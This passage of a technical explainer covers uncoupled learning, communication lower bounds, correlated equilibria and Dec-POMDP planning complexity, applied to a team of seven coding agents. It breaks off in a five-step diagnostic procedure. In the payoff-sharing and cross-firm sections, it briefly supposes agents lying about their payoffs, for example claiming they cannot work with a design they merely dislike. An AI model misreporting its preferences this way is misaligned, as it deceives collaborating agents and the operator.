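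### What memory changes

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, then let agents choose at random and remember past play. Time now runs in periods, and in each period all agents act at once and then see what everyone did. An agent's recall is the number of past periods its rule can use.

If agents recall only one period, no uncoupled rule that stays the same over time is sure to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The table shows a game in which all such rules fail. Each cell lists the row agent's payoff first and the column agent's second.

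| | Column plays X | Column plays Y | Column plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays X | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays Y | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays Z | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both agents to play Z. In every cell, at least one agent is making a best reply, meaning that it can't do better against the other's current action. That agent must repeat its action, because the other's payoffs, which it doesn't know, might make this cell the only equilibrium. If neither agent is playing Z, at most one of them can change its action, so they can't both switch to Z at once. If exactly one is playing Z, the other is making a best reply and so doesn't switch to Z. They therefore never reach the equilibrium unless they start there.

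If agents remember two periods instead of one, they can reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Each agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between the last two periods and its own action was a best reply to the others. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. If the agents play an equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it. If they repeat any other combination, at least one agent is not playing a best reply, so it picks at random again. With probability one, the random picks eventually produce an equilibrium twice in a row.

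This can take a long time. Seven agents with two actions each have 2⁷ = 128 combinations of actions. If only one is an equilibrium, the agents must play it twice in a row by chance, which takes about 128², or roughly 16,000, periods on average.

In *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014) worked out the minimum recall for games of every size. With random choice, one period is enough for all games only when there are two agents and one of them has two actions, so seven agents need two periods. They also found a deterministic rule that works for all games with a recall of three periods.

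Mixed equilibria are harder to reach. With a long enough recall, the long-run frequencies of play can approach an approximate equilibrium, but no finite recall can make the agents' probabilities settle in every game. Chance eventually produces a run of identical periods that fills the whole recall. An agent can't tell this run from settled play in another game where that combination is the equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that an agent can avoid this problem if it can permanently store a note that the search is over.

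If a language model has a log of past play in its context, its recall usually covers far more than two periods. If the operator clears the context after every job and shows the model only the latest result, its recall is one period. A file of notes that remains after the context is cleared would provide the kind of memory that mixed equilibria require.

Many learning agents see only their own actions and rewards, which is less information than these rules need. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) calls rules that use only this information completely uncoupled. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) reports that Yakov Babichenko proved that no such rule leads to pure equilibria in almost all games that have them, although some lead to approximate equilibria.

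### Learning rules with extra internal state

Agents can also avoid the limit in the 2003 theorem while still changing their strategies smoothly and without randomness. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) describes agents that anticipate changes in their payoffs. Each agent keeps a running average z that follows its payoffs p with a delay. The difference p − z roughly measures how fast the payoffs are changing, so the agent can respond to a forecast, p + c(p − z) for some constant c, instead of to p. In the 2003 proof, an agent does not react to being in the wrong place. With z, it can react to the movement that follows, and earlier work had shown that this can bring agents to the equilibrium of the server game.

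*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) extends this to almost any game with an isolated equilibrium in which every agent uses all its actions. For each such game, some rule with extra internal state converges to that equilibrium if the agents start close to it. But no single rule works for all games. The paper constructs pairs of games in which any rules that learn the mixed equilibrium of one can't learn that of the other. Choosing the right rule therefore requires some knowledge of the whole game, which separate learners lack.

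### How many rounds it takes

Uncoupled learning is also a form of communication. Each agent's payoffs are private, and it reveals information about them only through its actions. If n agents have two actions each, they reveal at most n bits per round. If finding an equilibrium requires C bits in Yao's communication model, it therefore takes at least C/n rounds. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, credit this observation to Conitzer and Sandholm and to Hart and Mansour. Unlike the 2003 theorem, this bound applies to uncoupled rules with any amount of memory, randomness or internal state.

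Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that n agents, each with two actions, need 2^Ω(n) rounds to reach even an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than some small fixed amount by changing its own strategy. The bound holds even if a small fraction of the agents may do anything.

The proof hides the equilibrium at the end of a path:

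1. The path runs through a network whose size is exponential in n. Two parties each hold part of the information about it, and they need 2^Ω(n) bits to find an end.
2. A continuous function f represents the path. Any point x for which f(x) is close to x reveals an end.
3. In the game, one side earns most by choosing the same point as the other, and the other earns most by choosing f of the first side's point. Both can be nearly satisfied only where f(x) is close to x, so any approximate equilibrium reveals an end of the path.

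Checking a proposed equilibrium takes far less communication, because each agent need only report whether it would gain by deviating.

Göös and Rubinstein proved a lower bound of N^(2−o(1)) bits on the communication between two agents with N actions each, where o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows. One agent could send its entire payoff table in about N² bits, so for large N no method does much better than sending the whole table.

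### Seven payoff tables

The exponential bound is almost uninformative for a team of seven. The exact bound is 2^(εn) bits, where n is the number of agents and ε is an unspecified small constant. If ε were 0.01, seven agents would need at least 2^0.07, or about 1.05, bits.

With seven agents and two actions each, every agent's payoff table has 128 entries, one for each combination of actions. At one byte per entry, each table takes 128 bytes and all seven take 896. Each agent can commit its table to a shared repository. All seven then run the same program, which checks the 128 combinations and picks the first pure equilibrium it finds, or computes a mixed one if there is none. Even without a message channel, the agents could encode their tables in their actions, at one bit per round, in 1,024 rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell acknowledge that signalling payoffs through play effectively removes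 the restriction to uncoupled rules.

Each agent's reward table doubles in size with every extra agent. With twenty agents, each table would have about a million entries, and with forty, about 1.1 trillion. But many large games can be described briefly. If an agent's reward depends only on its own action and those of two others, its table needs only eight entries.

Sharing tables also requires the agents to know their payoffs and report them honestly. A learner may know only the payoffs of combinations it has tried. An agent with its own interests may lie to steer the others towards its favourite design, for example by claiming that it can't work with one it merely dislikes.

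### When every agent knows every payoff

In 2023 Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove proved that in a certain game with two agents and three actions each, no continuous learning rule converges globally to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. This holds even if each agent's rule can use the other agent's payoffs.

Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong describe the theorem as showing that every rule fails from some starting points. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom co-wrote the original paper, say in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that it shows less. The theorem requires a measure of progress that falls at every step until the agents reach an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria connected to one another. The game is also *degenerate*, meaning that numerical coincidences in its payoffs give an agent more best replies than usual. Almost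 all games are non-degenerate.

Biggar and colleagues show that convergent rules do exist for every non-degenerate game. The simplest picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it from wherever the agents are. The drawback is that someone must already know the equilibrium. If a program could compute each step of this rule quickly, it could also find equilibria quickly:

1. Compute one step from any starting point, and draw a line through the two points.
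2. The chosen equilibrium lies on this line.
3. Biggar and colleagues give a fast method for finding any equilibrium on a given line.

Finding an equilibrium would then take only polynomial time, even though it is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Most computer scientists doubt this is possible. The paper's second family of rules divides the space of strategies into regions, each with its own equilibrium, and moves roughly towards the equilibrium of the current region. Computing these steps quickly would imply that NP = RP, which is equally unlikely and would mean that fast randomized programs could solve every problem in NP.

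Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of every convergent rule, which would mean that P = PPAD if any such rule has steps that are always quick to compute. The conjecture remains open because a rule with quick steps might still need exponentially many of them. Its steps could be so small that no fast program could follow the rule long enough to get any information about the equilibrium.

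These results concern how the work grows with the size of the game, so they don't prevent seven agents from solving a game with 128 combinations.

### Agents that act at different times

Most of these results assume that the agents all act at the same time. In *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics*, Jaggard, Schapira and Wright (2009) instead let an adversary decide which agents act at each step, provided that every agent keeps getting turns. No agent crashes, and everyone sees every action immediately. They prove that the adversary can keep the agents from ever settling if the agents' rules have bounded recall, ignore the agent's own past actions, and have two or more stable outcomes. One rule that meets the first two conditions is to always make the best reply to what the others did last, with a fixed way of breaking ties.

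Suppose seven agents must choose between an old and a new message format. Each picks the old one if all six others are using it, and otherwise picks the new one. Everyone using the old format is stable, and so is everyone using the new one. Suppose only agent 1 starts on the new format, and agents 1 and 2 then choose again at the same time. Agent 1 sees the other six on the old format and switches back, while agent 2 sees agent 1 on the new format and adopts it. If agents 2 and 3 choose next, then 3 and 4, and so on in a cycle, the new format passes from agent to agent forever. This schedule leaves each agent idle for five steps at a time. If every agent chooses at least once in any five consecutive steps, the team always settles on one format.

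The proof uses the method of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in which an adversary keeps the outcome undecided. Their theorem depends on the possibility of a crash, whereas this result holds because the rules are narrow.

Both conditions on the rules are necessary. Jaggard and colleagues give examples with several stable outcomes in which the agents always settle. In one, they settle because an agent remembers the whole history, and in another, because agents take their own current action into account. An operator can therefore try telling agents to keep their current choice unless they have a good reason to change it.

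The 2009 paper also claims the result for randomized rules, but the journal version, *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, 2017), states it only for deterministic ones. Because language models that sample their outputs are randomized, it is safer to treat the theorem as a warning about what may happen with them.

### Settling for a correlated equilibrium

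Separate learners can reliably reach a correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, some process draws a combination of actions at random and tells each agent only its own action, and no agent gains by disobeying. For example, if a test server fails whenever two agents use it at once, a public coin toss can decide which of them goes first. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which each agent's action is drawn independently.

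Agents can reach correlated equilibria by reducing regret. An agent's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned by always playing that action, with the others' actions unchanged. No-regret learning brings the average regret for every action down to zero or below. Reaching a correlated equilibrium requires a stricter version based on *internal regret*, which is how much more the agent would have earned if it had replaced action j with action k every time it played j.

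Under Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching rule, an agent switches actions with probability proportional to its average internal regret. Suppose an agent used server 1 in 40 of the last 100 rounds, including the latest, and would have earned 20 more in total by using server 2 in those 40 rounds. Its average internal regret is 20/100 = 0.2. It switches to server 2 in the next round with probability 0.2/μ, where μ is a constant large enough to keep changes gradual. With μ = 4, the probability is 5 per cent. If all agents follow this rule, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

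This rule is uncoupled because each agent uses only its own payoffs and the history of play. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a conservation law under which coordination must enter through either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule. Here the history that all agents have seen can serve as the public coin.

Correlated equilibria also require far less communication. The table gives the bounds that Göös and Rubinstein report for two agents with N actions each. Ordinary no-regret learning reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each agent must decide whether to follow its recommended action before learning what that action is.

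| Approximate equilibrium | Bits of communication |
|---|---|
| Nash | At least N^(2−o(1)) |
| Correlated | At most order N log N |
| Coarse correlated | At most a power of log N |

Babichenko and Rubinstein report that for n agents with a fixed number of actions each, the communication needed to reach even an exact correlated equilibrium grows polynomially with n rather than exponentially. Jaggard and colleagues note that the guarantees of no-regret learning still hold when agents act at irregular times, if every agent acts at least once within some fixed number of steps.

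The guarantee covers long-run averages, not what agents do in any particular round. In Talebi's simulation of a game with two agents, behaviour under regret matching stayed unstable even when averaged over 200 rounds. Low regret also doesn't mean the agents have found a good outcome.

### Shared rewards

When all agents receive the same reward, each knows the others' payoffs from its own, so uncoupled rules no longer deprive agents of information about payoffs. The agents can then easily reach a pure equilibrium by taking turns, with each changing its action only when this raises the reward. The reward keeps rising until no single change can improve it, which must happen eventually because there are only finitely many combinations of actions. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules also reach equilibrium in some other special families of games, including two-agent games where one agent's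 gain is the other's loss.

However, the agents may still settle on a poor equilibrium. Suppose two agents can each use an old or a new interface, and both receive the reward shown:

| | B uses the new interface | B uses the old interface |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the new interface | 10 | 0 |
| A uses the old interface | 0 | 6 |

If B uses the new interface with probability p, A earns 10p on average by using the new one and 6(1 − p) by using the old one. The new interface is better for A only if p is above 0.375. If both agents start by using the new interface with probability 0.3, each earns an average of 3 from the new one and 4.2 from the old one, so both learn to use the old one. They then earn 6 each time instead of the 10 they could have earned.

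Neither agent can discover this by experimenting alone, because using the new interface while the other uses the old one earns nothing. No-regret learning doesn't help either, because once both have settled on the old interface, each calculates that it would have earned less with the new one and so has no regret.

### Joint training

Joint training adjusts all the agents with one procedure that has access to all their rewards. It isn't uncoupled, so the theorems about uncoupled learning don't apply. In the interface game, a trainer that tries whole combinations finds that 10 is more than 6 and trains both agents to use the new interface. For seven agents with two actions each, it would have to compare 128 combinations. The search becomes much harder in games whose situation changes from step to step.

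Giving all agents the same weights removes separate learning, but it doesn't guarantee the better outcome. Suppose two copies of one model each use the new interface with probability p, independently. Their expected reward is

10p² + 6(1 − p)²,

and its slope is 32p − 12, which is negative when p is below 0.375. If training starts at p = 0.3 and improves the reward in small steps, it therefore lowers p, and both copies end up with the old interface, just as the separate learners did. Joint training escapes only if it also tries combinations far from the agents' current habits. Training could start from several values of p, for instance, or the trainer could occasionally make both copies use the new interface together.

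If the best outcome requires different actions, the copies also need names or roles, as in the tests with unlabelled copies.

### Trained by different firms or as one team

Models that different firms train separately come closest to meeting the assumptions of uncoupled learning. Each firm uses its own rewards, usually keeps them private, and can observe only how the other firms' models behave. The 2003 theorem doesn't apply well to these models, because their training uses randomness and a long record of past behaviour. The bounds on communication apply better, since they cover every uncoupled rule. If the models can communicate, they can exchange many bits per round, which reduces the number of rounds but not the total number of bits needed. They may also have incentives to misreport their rewards.

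These bounds concern the hardest games. Two firms' models play a much easier game when both gain from a common file format. A published standard would probably be enough for them to coordinate, because each firm could train its model to follow the standard without knowing the other's rewards. The bounds also matter only while the agents are still adapting to each other. A deployed model's weights stay fixed between updates, so it can adapt only through its context and any notes it keeps.

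The theorems about uncoupled learning don't cover copies that one developer trains as a team for a shared reward. They also don't cover the seven coding agents, whose weights don't change during the work and who have no separate rewards. An operator could still create separate interests by accident, for example by privately telling one agent to finish as fast as possible and another to allow no bugs. Each would then adapt to the other without knowing the other's goal. The operator can avoid this by putting both goals in the common prompt, with a rule for which takes priority.

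## The cost of computing a joint plan with partial views and limited memory

Even if the seven coding agents share one goal, tell each other the truth and start from the same beliefs, someone must still work out what each of them should do in every situation it might face. This is much harder for a team whose members see different things than for a single agent.

### A team with partial views

Suppose two agents look after a service that is either healthy or stuck. Every hour, each agent restarts its half of the service or waits, and then sees its own alarm, which is right 80 per cent of the time. A stuck service recovers only if both agents restart in the same hour, and every other restart costs money. The agents can't talk to each other, and they need a plan for the next five hours.

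The standard model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) defines it by eight components:

- a set of agents
- a set of states (here, healthy and stuck)
- a set of actions for each agent (restart and wait)
- a set of observations for each agent (alarm and no alarm)
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions
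- the probability of each combination of observations, given the state
- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and the actions
- a horizon, which is the number of steps (five)

A policy gives one agent an action for every sequence of observations it could have seen. A joint policy contains one policy per agent, and solving the Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. The planner knows every probability and may prepare all the policies together, but once the agents start to act, each chooses actions using only its own observations. A Dec-POMDP with one agent is a POMDP, and if that agent also sees the state directly, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

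In the example, an agent makes its first choice before any alarm. Its second choice can depend on two possible observations, its third on four possible sequences, and so on, so a policy must specify 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices. With two actions, each agent has 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion, and there are 2⁶² pairs of policies, or about 4.6 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 146 years to check them all. If the task lasts ten hours instead of five, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ pairs.

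A problem with many candidate plans can still be easy, because a clever method may skip nearly all of them. Such a method exists for a single agent.

### Why separate histories make planning harder

An agent working alone can replace its history with a belief, which is a probability for each state. If the service was equally likely to be healthy or stuck before the alarm sounded, the belief becomes an 80 per cent chance that it is stuck. The agent can then forget the alarm, because the belief contains everything from its history that could improve its next choice.

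With two agents, this belief is not enough, because an agent whose alarm sounds must also predict whether its partner will restart, which depends on what the partner saw. The chance that the partner's alarm is sounding too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If both agents restart whenever they see an alarm, one of them restarts alone in 32 per cent of cases. Over several hours, each agent must consider every history its partner may have had and what the partner would do after each one under its policy.

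Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given amount is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents from two upwards, if there are fewer steps than states. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NEXP if a program can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the length of the question. NEXP-complete questions are the hardest in this class. No program can answer them all in polynomial time, and this result, unlike most of its kind, doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. In the worst case, an exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the question.

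The proof turns a puzzle about tiles into a task for two agents:

1. The puzzle gives some kinds of square tile and rules for which may lie next to each other, and asks whether they can fill an n × n grid with a particular tile in the corner. The number n takes only about log n digits to write, so the grid is exponentially larger than its description. Computer scientists already knew that this puzzle is NEXP-complete.
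2. In the task, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own square.
3. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for example because the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or because both agents have the same square and name different tiles. Otherwise it loses nothing.
4. The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same complete and correct tiling. A plan with an expected reward of zero therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

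For a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 squares, the environment needs only 40 steps to reveal each agent's square, but each agent's policy must assign a tile to each of the more than one million squares. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would only have to find two tiles that suit that pair, which is easy. The problem is hard because each agent must choose its tile without knowing what the other has seen.

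The problem can be just as hard when the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. Bernstein and colleagues prove this for three or more agents by adding one that sees everything but has only one action, so it can neither help the others nor tell them what it sees. Accepting a nearly optimal plan doesn't avoid the difficulty either. According to Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that approximating the best joint policy is also in this class.

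### Conditions that make the problem easier

Planning becomes easier if the agents can share what they see or if their work is independent. The table lists the main cases. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. Solutions to problems in NP can be checked in polynomial time, and problems in P can be solved in polynomial time.

| Agents and what they see | Messages | Difficulty over a fixed number of steps |
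|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | None needed | P |
| One agent with a partial view | None needed | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents with separate partial views | None, or at a price | NEXP-complete |
| Several agents with separate partial views | Free and instant | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents whose combined views reveal the state | Free and instant | P |
| The same, with independent work | None, or at a price | NP-complete |
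| The same, with one shared destination and equal costs | None | P |

Pynadath and Tambe (2011) proved in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that free communication lowers the complexity of computing a joint plan from NEXP to PSPACE. If every agent broadcasts each observation, all of them hold the same history. The team is then equivalent to a single agent that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions, and that agent can use beliefs again.

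Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and correctly and that agents remember everything. The seven coding agents don't meet these conditions, because a message may wait in the queue for a long time and reading everyone's observations takes up context. Goldman and Zilberstein show that if each message carries a penalty, finding the best joint plan is as hard in the worst case as it is without messages, because the penalty may be so high that the best plan never sends any.

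Planning is hard even for a single agent if its view is partial. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) points out that planning for an MDP takes on the order of K⁴ steps when the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon are each at most K, while exact planning for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard even without random noise in the observations. Approximate planning is also hard.

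**Independent work.** Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two robots that must meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but can't see the other, and a move sometimes fails. Neither robot affects where the other goes or what it sees, so a robot can't learn anything more about its partner from its own earlier positions. Each policy can therefore depend on just the current position and the time. With two positions, two actions and five steps, a policy specifies ten choices instead of 31, which leaves 1,024 policies per robot. Larger problems may still have exponentially many policies, but each is short and quick to check, so the problem is in NP.

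If the robots have only one possible meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, the problem becomes easy, because each robot can plan its own fastest route. It stays easy with several meeting places as long as a robot never gains by changing its destination on the way.

Coding agents are nearly independent when each works in its own branch with its own tests, until one agent's commit changes another's test results. Agreeing on interfaces before work starts is somewhat like fixing the meeting place, because each agent can then plan its own part without predicting what the others will do.

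### No fixed horizon

When a team runs indefinitely, planners usually discount later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for only βᵗ times its value, for some β below 1. The exact problem is then undecidable, meaning that no program can always determine whether some policy earns at least a given amount. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes that this is true even of POMDPs, which have only one agent.

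Undecidability matters less in practice than it may seem, because a finite horizon is enough for an approximate solution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.9, everything after step 44 adds less than 0.1 to a total of at most 10, so the planner can ignore those steps. But 44 steps is already a very long horizon for exact methods. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* studies a single agent that may be in any of several environments, and its faster algorithm solved problems with horizons of up to seven.

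### Agents with a fixed amount of memory

Limiting what each agent can remember also makes the problem solvable. In a finite-state controller, the agent's memory is always in one of k nodes. Each node specifies an action and, for each possible observation, the next node. With two nodes, two actions and two observations, there are 2² × 2⁴ = 64 deterministic controllers, so two agents have 64² = 4,096 possible pairs.

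A program can compute the exact discounted value of any such pair, even over an infinite horizon. In the stuck-service example, the two controllers and the service together have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. Each configuration's value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the configurations that can follow, which gives eight linear equations. The program can then find the best pair by checking all 4,096, so the problem is decidable for controllers of a fixed size.

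The best pair of small controllers may be much worse than the best plan. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, explain that an optimal policy may need infinitely many nodes, though with discounting, a finite number is enough to get within any chosen ε of the optimum. That number can be huge. For example, a controller that remembers every sequence of two possible observations over 44 steps has about 17.6 trillion nodes. Their algorithm alternates between adding nodes and removing or improving existing ones, and the value of its policy approaches the optimum if it can run long enough. They expect it to run out of time or memory first in most cases, so they also offer a faster version without this guarantee.

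Randomness can partly make up for missing memory. Suppose a database needs a backup and a clean-up in strict alternation, but the agent can't observe which is due. It earns 1 for doing the right job and loses 1 for doing the wrong one, after which the same job remains due. The table shows the best long-run average reward for one agent, and for two agents that earn 1 only if both do the right job and otherwise lose 1.

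| What an agent can use | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| No memory and no randomness | −1 | −1 |
| No memory, but its own coin | 0 | −0.5 |
| No memory, but a coin that both agents see | – | 0 |
| One bit of memory | 1 | 1 |

Without memory or randomness, the agent always does the same job and gets stuck once the other is due. Flipping a coin to choose the job lets it continue. Two agents with separate coins both pick the right job only a quarter of the time, and a shared coin raises this to half. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues call such a shared source of randomness a correlation device. It helps the agents coordinate even though it carries no information about the state or each other's observations. One bit of memory works better than a shared coin if the agents know which job comes first.

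A language model with a limited context is also a finite controller in principle, but it has far too many possible contexts for a planner to compare. In practice, the coding team risks losing one important bit, such as which of two alternating jobs somebody did last. The team can avoid this by writing that bit to the repository.

### Sharing some of the information

Agents on a team can often share part of what they see. To plan for such a team, one can imagine a coordinator who knows only the information that all the agents share. At each step, the coordinator gives each agent a rule that turns its private information into an action. The team can then be treated as a single agent that chooses rules instead of actions.

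The number of possible rules depends on how much information stays private. Suppose two agents each receive one of two observations at every step and choose between two actions. If the agents never share their observations, each has a private history of four observations by the fifth step. There are 16 such histories, so each agent has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules, which makes about 4.3 billion pairs of rules. If each observation reaches the other agent one step late, only the latest one is private. Each agent then has four possible rules, and the coordinator has 16 pairs to consider.

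The shared history still grows, so the coordinator also needs a way to shorten it. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) shows that for several standard ways of sharing, a simple summary of limited length lets the coordinator find an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, provided the observations carry enough information about the state. The paper also proves hardness results that explain why both this assumption and the sharing are needed. Its learning method needs quasi-polynomial time and data.

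Quasi-polynomial growth, such as n to the power log n, is faster than polynomial growth but slower than exponential growth. For n = 1,000, n to the power log n is about 10³⁰ with base-2 logarithms, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. This is a large improvement in theory, but 10³⁰ steps are still too many to run in practice.

*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) considers agents that must also learn what to communicate. Roughly, in a quasi-classical structure, if one agent's action affects what another sees, the second also knows what the first knew when it acted. The paper gives planning and learning algorithms with proven guarantees for such teams, under further conditions on how they share information. Without these conditions, the problem can become intractable again.

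The coding agents can approximate this structure by attaching the evidence for a change to its commit. If an agent removes a function because a log showed that nothing calls it, the commit should include the log. Anyone who later works on the changed code then knows what the first agent knew, and needn't consider every reason it might have had.

### Learning in games whose state changes

If the agents have different rewards, planning means finding an equilibrium instead of one best plan. The usual model is a Markov game, in which every agent sees the state but has its own reward, and all the agents' actions affect the next state. The agents play many episodes of H steps each.

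In a game whose state doesn't change, players can learn separately with low regret and so reach a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that this doesn't extend to Markov games. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm that all players run independently can guarantee each of them low regret. This holds for three players, and for two if they use only *Markov policies*, which depend on just the current state and step. It holds even if the algorithm's designer knows the whole game.

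For two players, the proof shows that such an algorithm would also find Nash equilibria quickly:

1. Take any two-player game G. Build a Markov game in which the players play G many times per episode and see each other's moves.
2. Suppose the algorithm produces T pairs of policies, one per episode, with low regret for both players. Then neither player could gain much by switching to any one fixed policy for all T episodes.
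3. One such policy watches the opponent's first few moves to work out which of its T policies it is using, and then makes the best reply. This takes a number of rounds that grows only with log T, so most of the episode remains unless T is exponentially large.
4. Since even this policy would gain little, in some round both players must already have been making nearly the best reply to each other. They also chose their actions independently. Their strategies in that round are therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium of G, and a program can find it by checking every round, state and pair of policies.

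Finding such equilibria is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm would imply P = PPAD. This argument could fail if policies may depend on earlier moves, because players could then punish anyone who departs from their policy. Foster and colleagues therefore add a third player, the "kibitzer" (Yiddish for an onlooker who gives advice). The kibitzer names a player and an action, and earns whatever that player would have gained by switching to that action. The others can't punish the kibitzer effectively, because it can always secure at least zero.

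The result also covers central algorithms that must produce policies under which the players choose independently. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives the general reason: if a central algorithm can't compute an equilibrium efficiently, separate learners can't either.

Foster and colleagues also prove that when the game is unknown, learning takes a number of queries exponential in the number of players, even with unlimited computing power, unless the number of episodes is also exponential. The constants in this bound are unknown, as they are in the bounds on approximate equilibria, so it is uninformative for seven players.

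### Exceptions and newer results

The theorem no longer applies if players measure regret only against Markov policies. A player without memory can't recognize which policy its opponent is using, so step 3 of the proof fails. Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm by Erez and co-authors that achieves low regret in this weaker sense. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, add that its guarantee holds only if players can't influence each other's state transitions.

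The weaker standard can miss a large gain. In one example, the opponent picks 1 or 2 at random in the first step and repeats its choice in the second. The player earns 1/2 if the opponent's first choice is 1, and another 1/2 if the player matches the opponent's second choice. A player without memory earns 1/2 on average whatever it does. A player that remembers its first reward can infer the opponent's choice, match it, and earn 3/4 on average.

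Players can also avoid this limit by sharing random numbers. They can then draw a whole combination of policies together, so their choices in a round need not be independent and step 4 fails. Foster and colleagues describe how to turn an existing method, V-learning, into one whose total regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so regret per episode tends to zero. The players first learn separately, then use shared random bits to play the result. An operator who controls all the agents can easily supply these bits, but competing firms would need to agree on a public source.

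Yorulmaz and colleagues extended the hardness result to discounted games in which players share no randomness and cannot see each other's policies or rewards. Their proof relies on "ETH for PPAD", an assumption that certain equilibrium problems take nearly exponential time. They also give an independent learning method that approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. After T episodes of H steps, the method's error is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). Halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes if H = 1 and about 1,300 times as many if H = 10. Discounting keeps the relevant horizon short, which makes the method quasi-polynomial.

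These results do not apply to a small team with one shared reward if every agent sees the state. Finding the best joint plan is then an ordinary MDP in which each action combines the agents' individual actions. No agent can gain by deviating from the best plan, since any improvement for one would be an improvement for all. With many agents, however, there are too many combinations to search, so learning methods often settle for a weaker guarantee. The method in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints* (Xiong and Singh, 2026) guarantees only that no single agent can raise the team's reward by much on its own. In the earlier game with two interfaces, both agents staying with the old one would satisfy this guarantee. In return, the method rarely needs communication. Reducing the permitted error tenfold multiplies the rounds of communication by about 5.6, though the number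 of samples rises about 560-fold.

### Trained teams

Training all the agents together does not remove the difficulty. In the theorem of Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, a central planner already knows every probability and writes all the policies, and only execution is decentralized. Joint training searches for those same policies, usually with less information, so no training procedure can find the best joint policy for every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time.

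A trained team may still do well, because the theorem concerns the hardest problems and the best possible plan. The problems in the proof contain an exponentially large puzzle, while people usually divide software projects into parts chosen to be fairly independent. The team may also do good work with a plan that is far from optimal. But good results on familiar projects don't guarantee that the same agents will find a good plan for a project in which every part depends on every other.

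Each of the seven coding agents decides what to do next from its prompt, its own work and what the others have told it, without anyone writing down a Dec-POMDP. The operator can make those decisions easier through the choice of tasks. If two parts of the program must constantly be adjusted to fit each other, giving both to one agent is often better than looking for a plan that lets two agents share them.

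## Telling a proven limit from a shortcoming of the agents

When a team of agents fails to coordinate, success may have been provably impossible under the given conditions, or the agents may have missed an available solution. If success was impossible, the operator has to change the conditions or set an easier goal. Otherwise, a better prompt, a few lines of ordinary code or a newer model may be enough.

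### A procedure in five steps

Suppose the seven coding agents have argued about a date format for two hours, and their code now contains two formats. The operator can look for the cause as follows:

1. *State the bound for the exact setting.* List the timing, the possible faults, the channels and the required outcome, and look for a theorem that matches all of them. Unbounded delays and a possible crash suggest the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. But these agents also share a server that lets only the first of them create a given branch, and with such a server consensus is possible.
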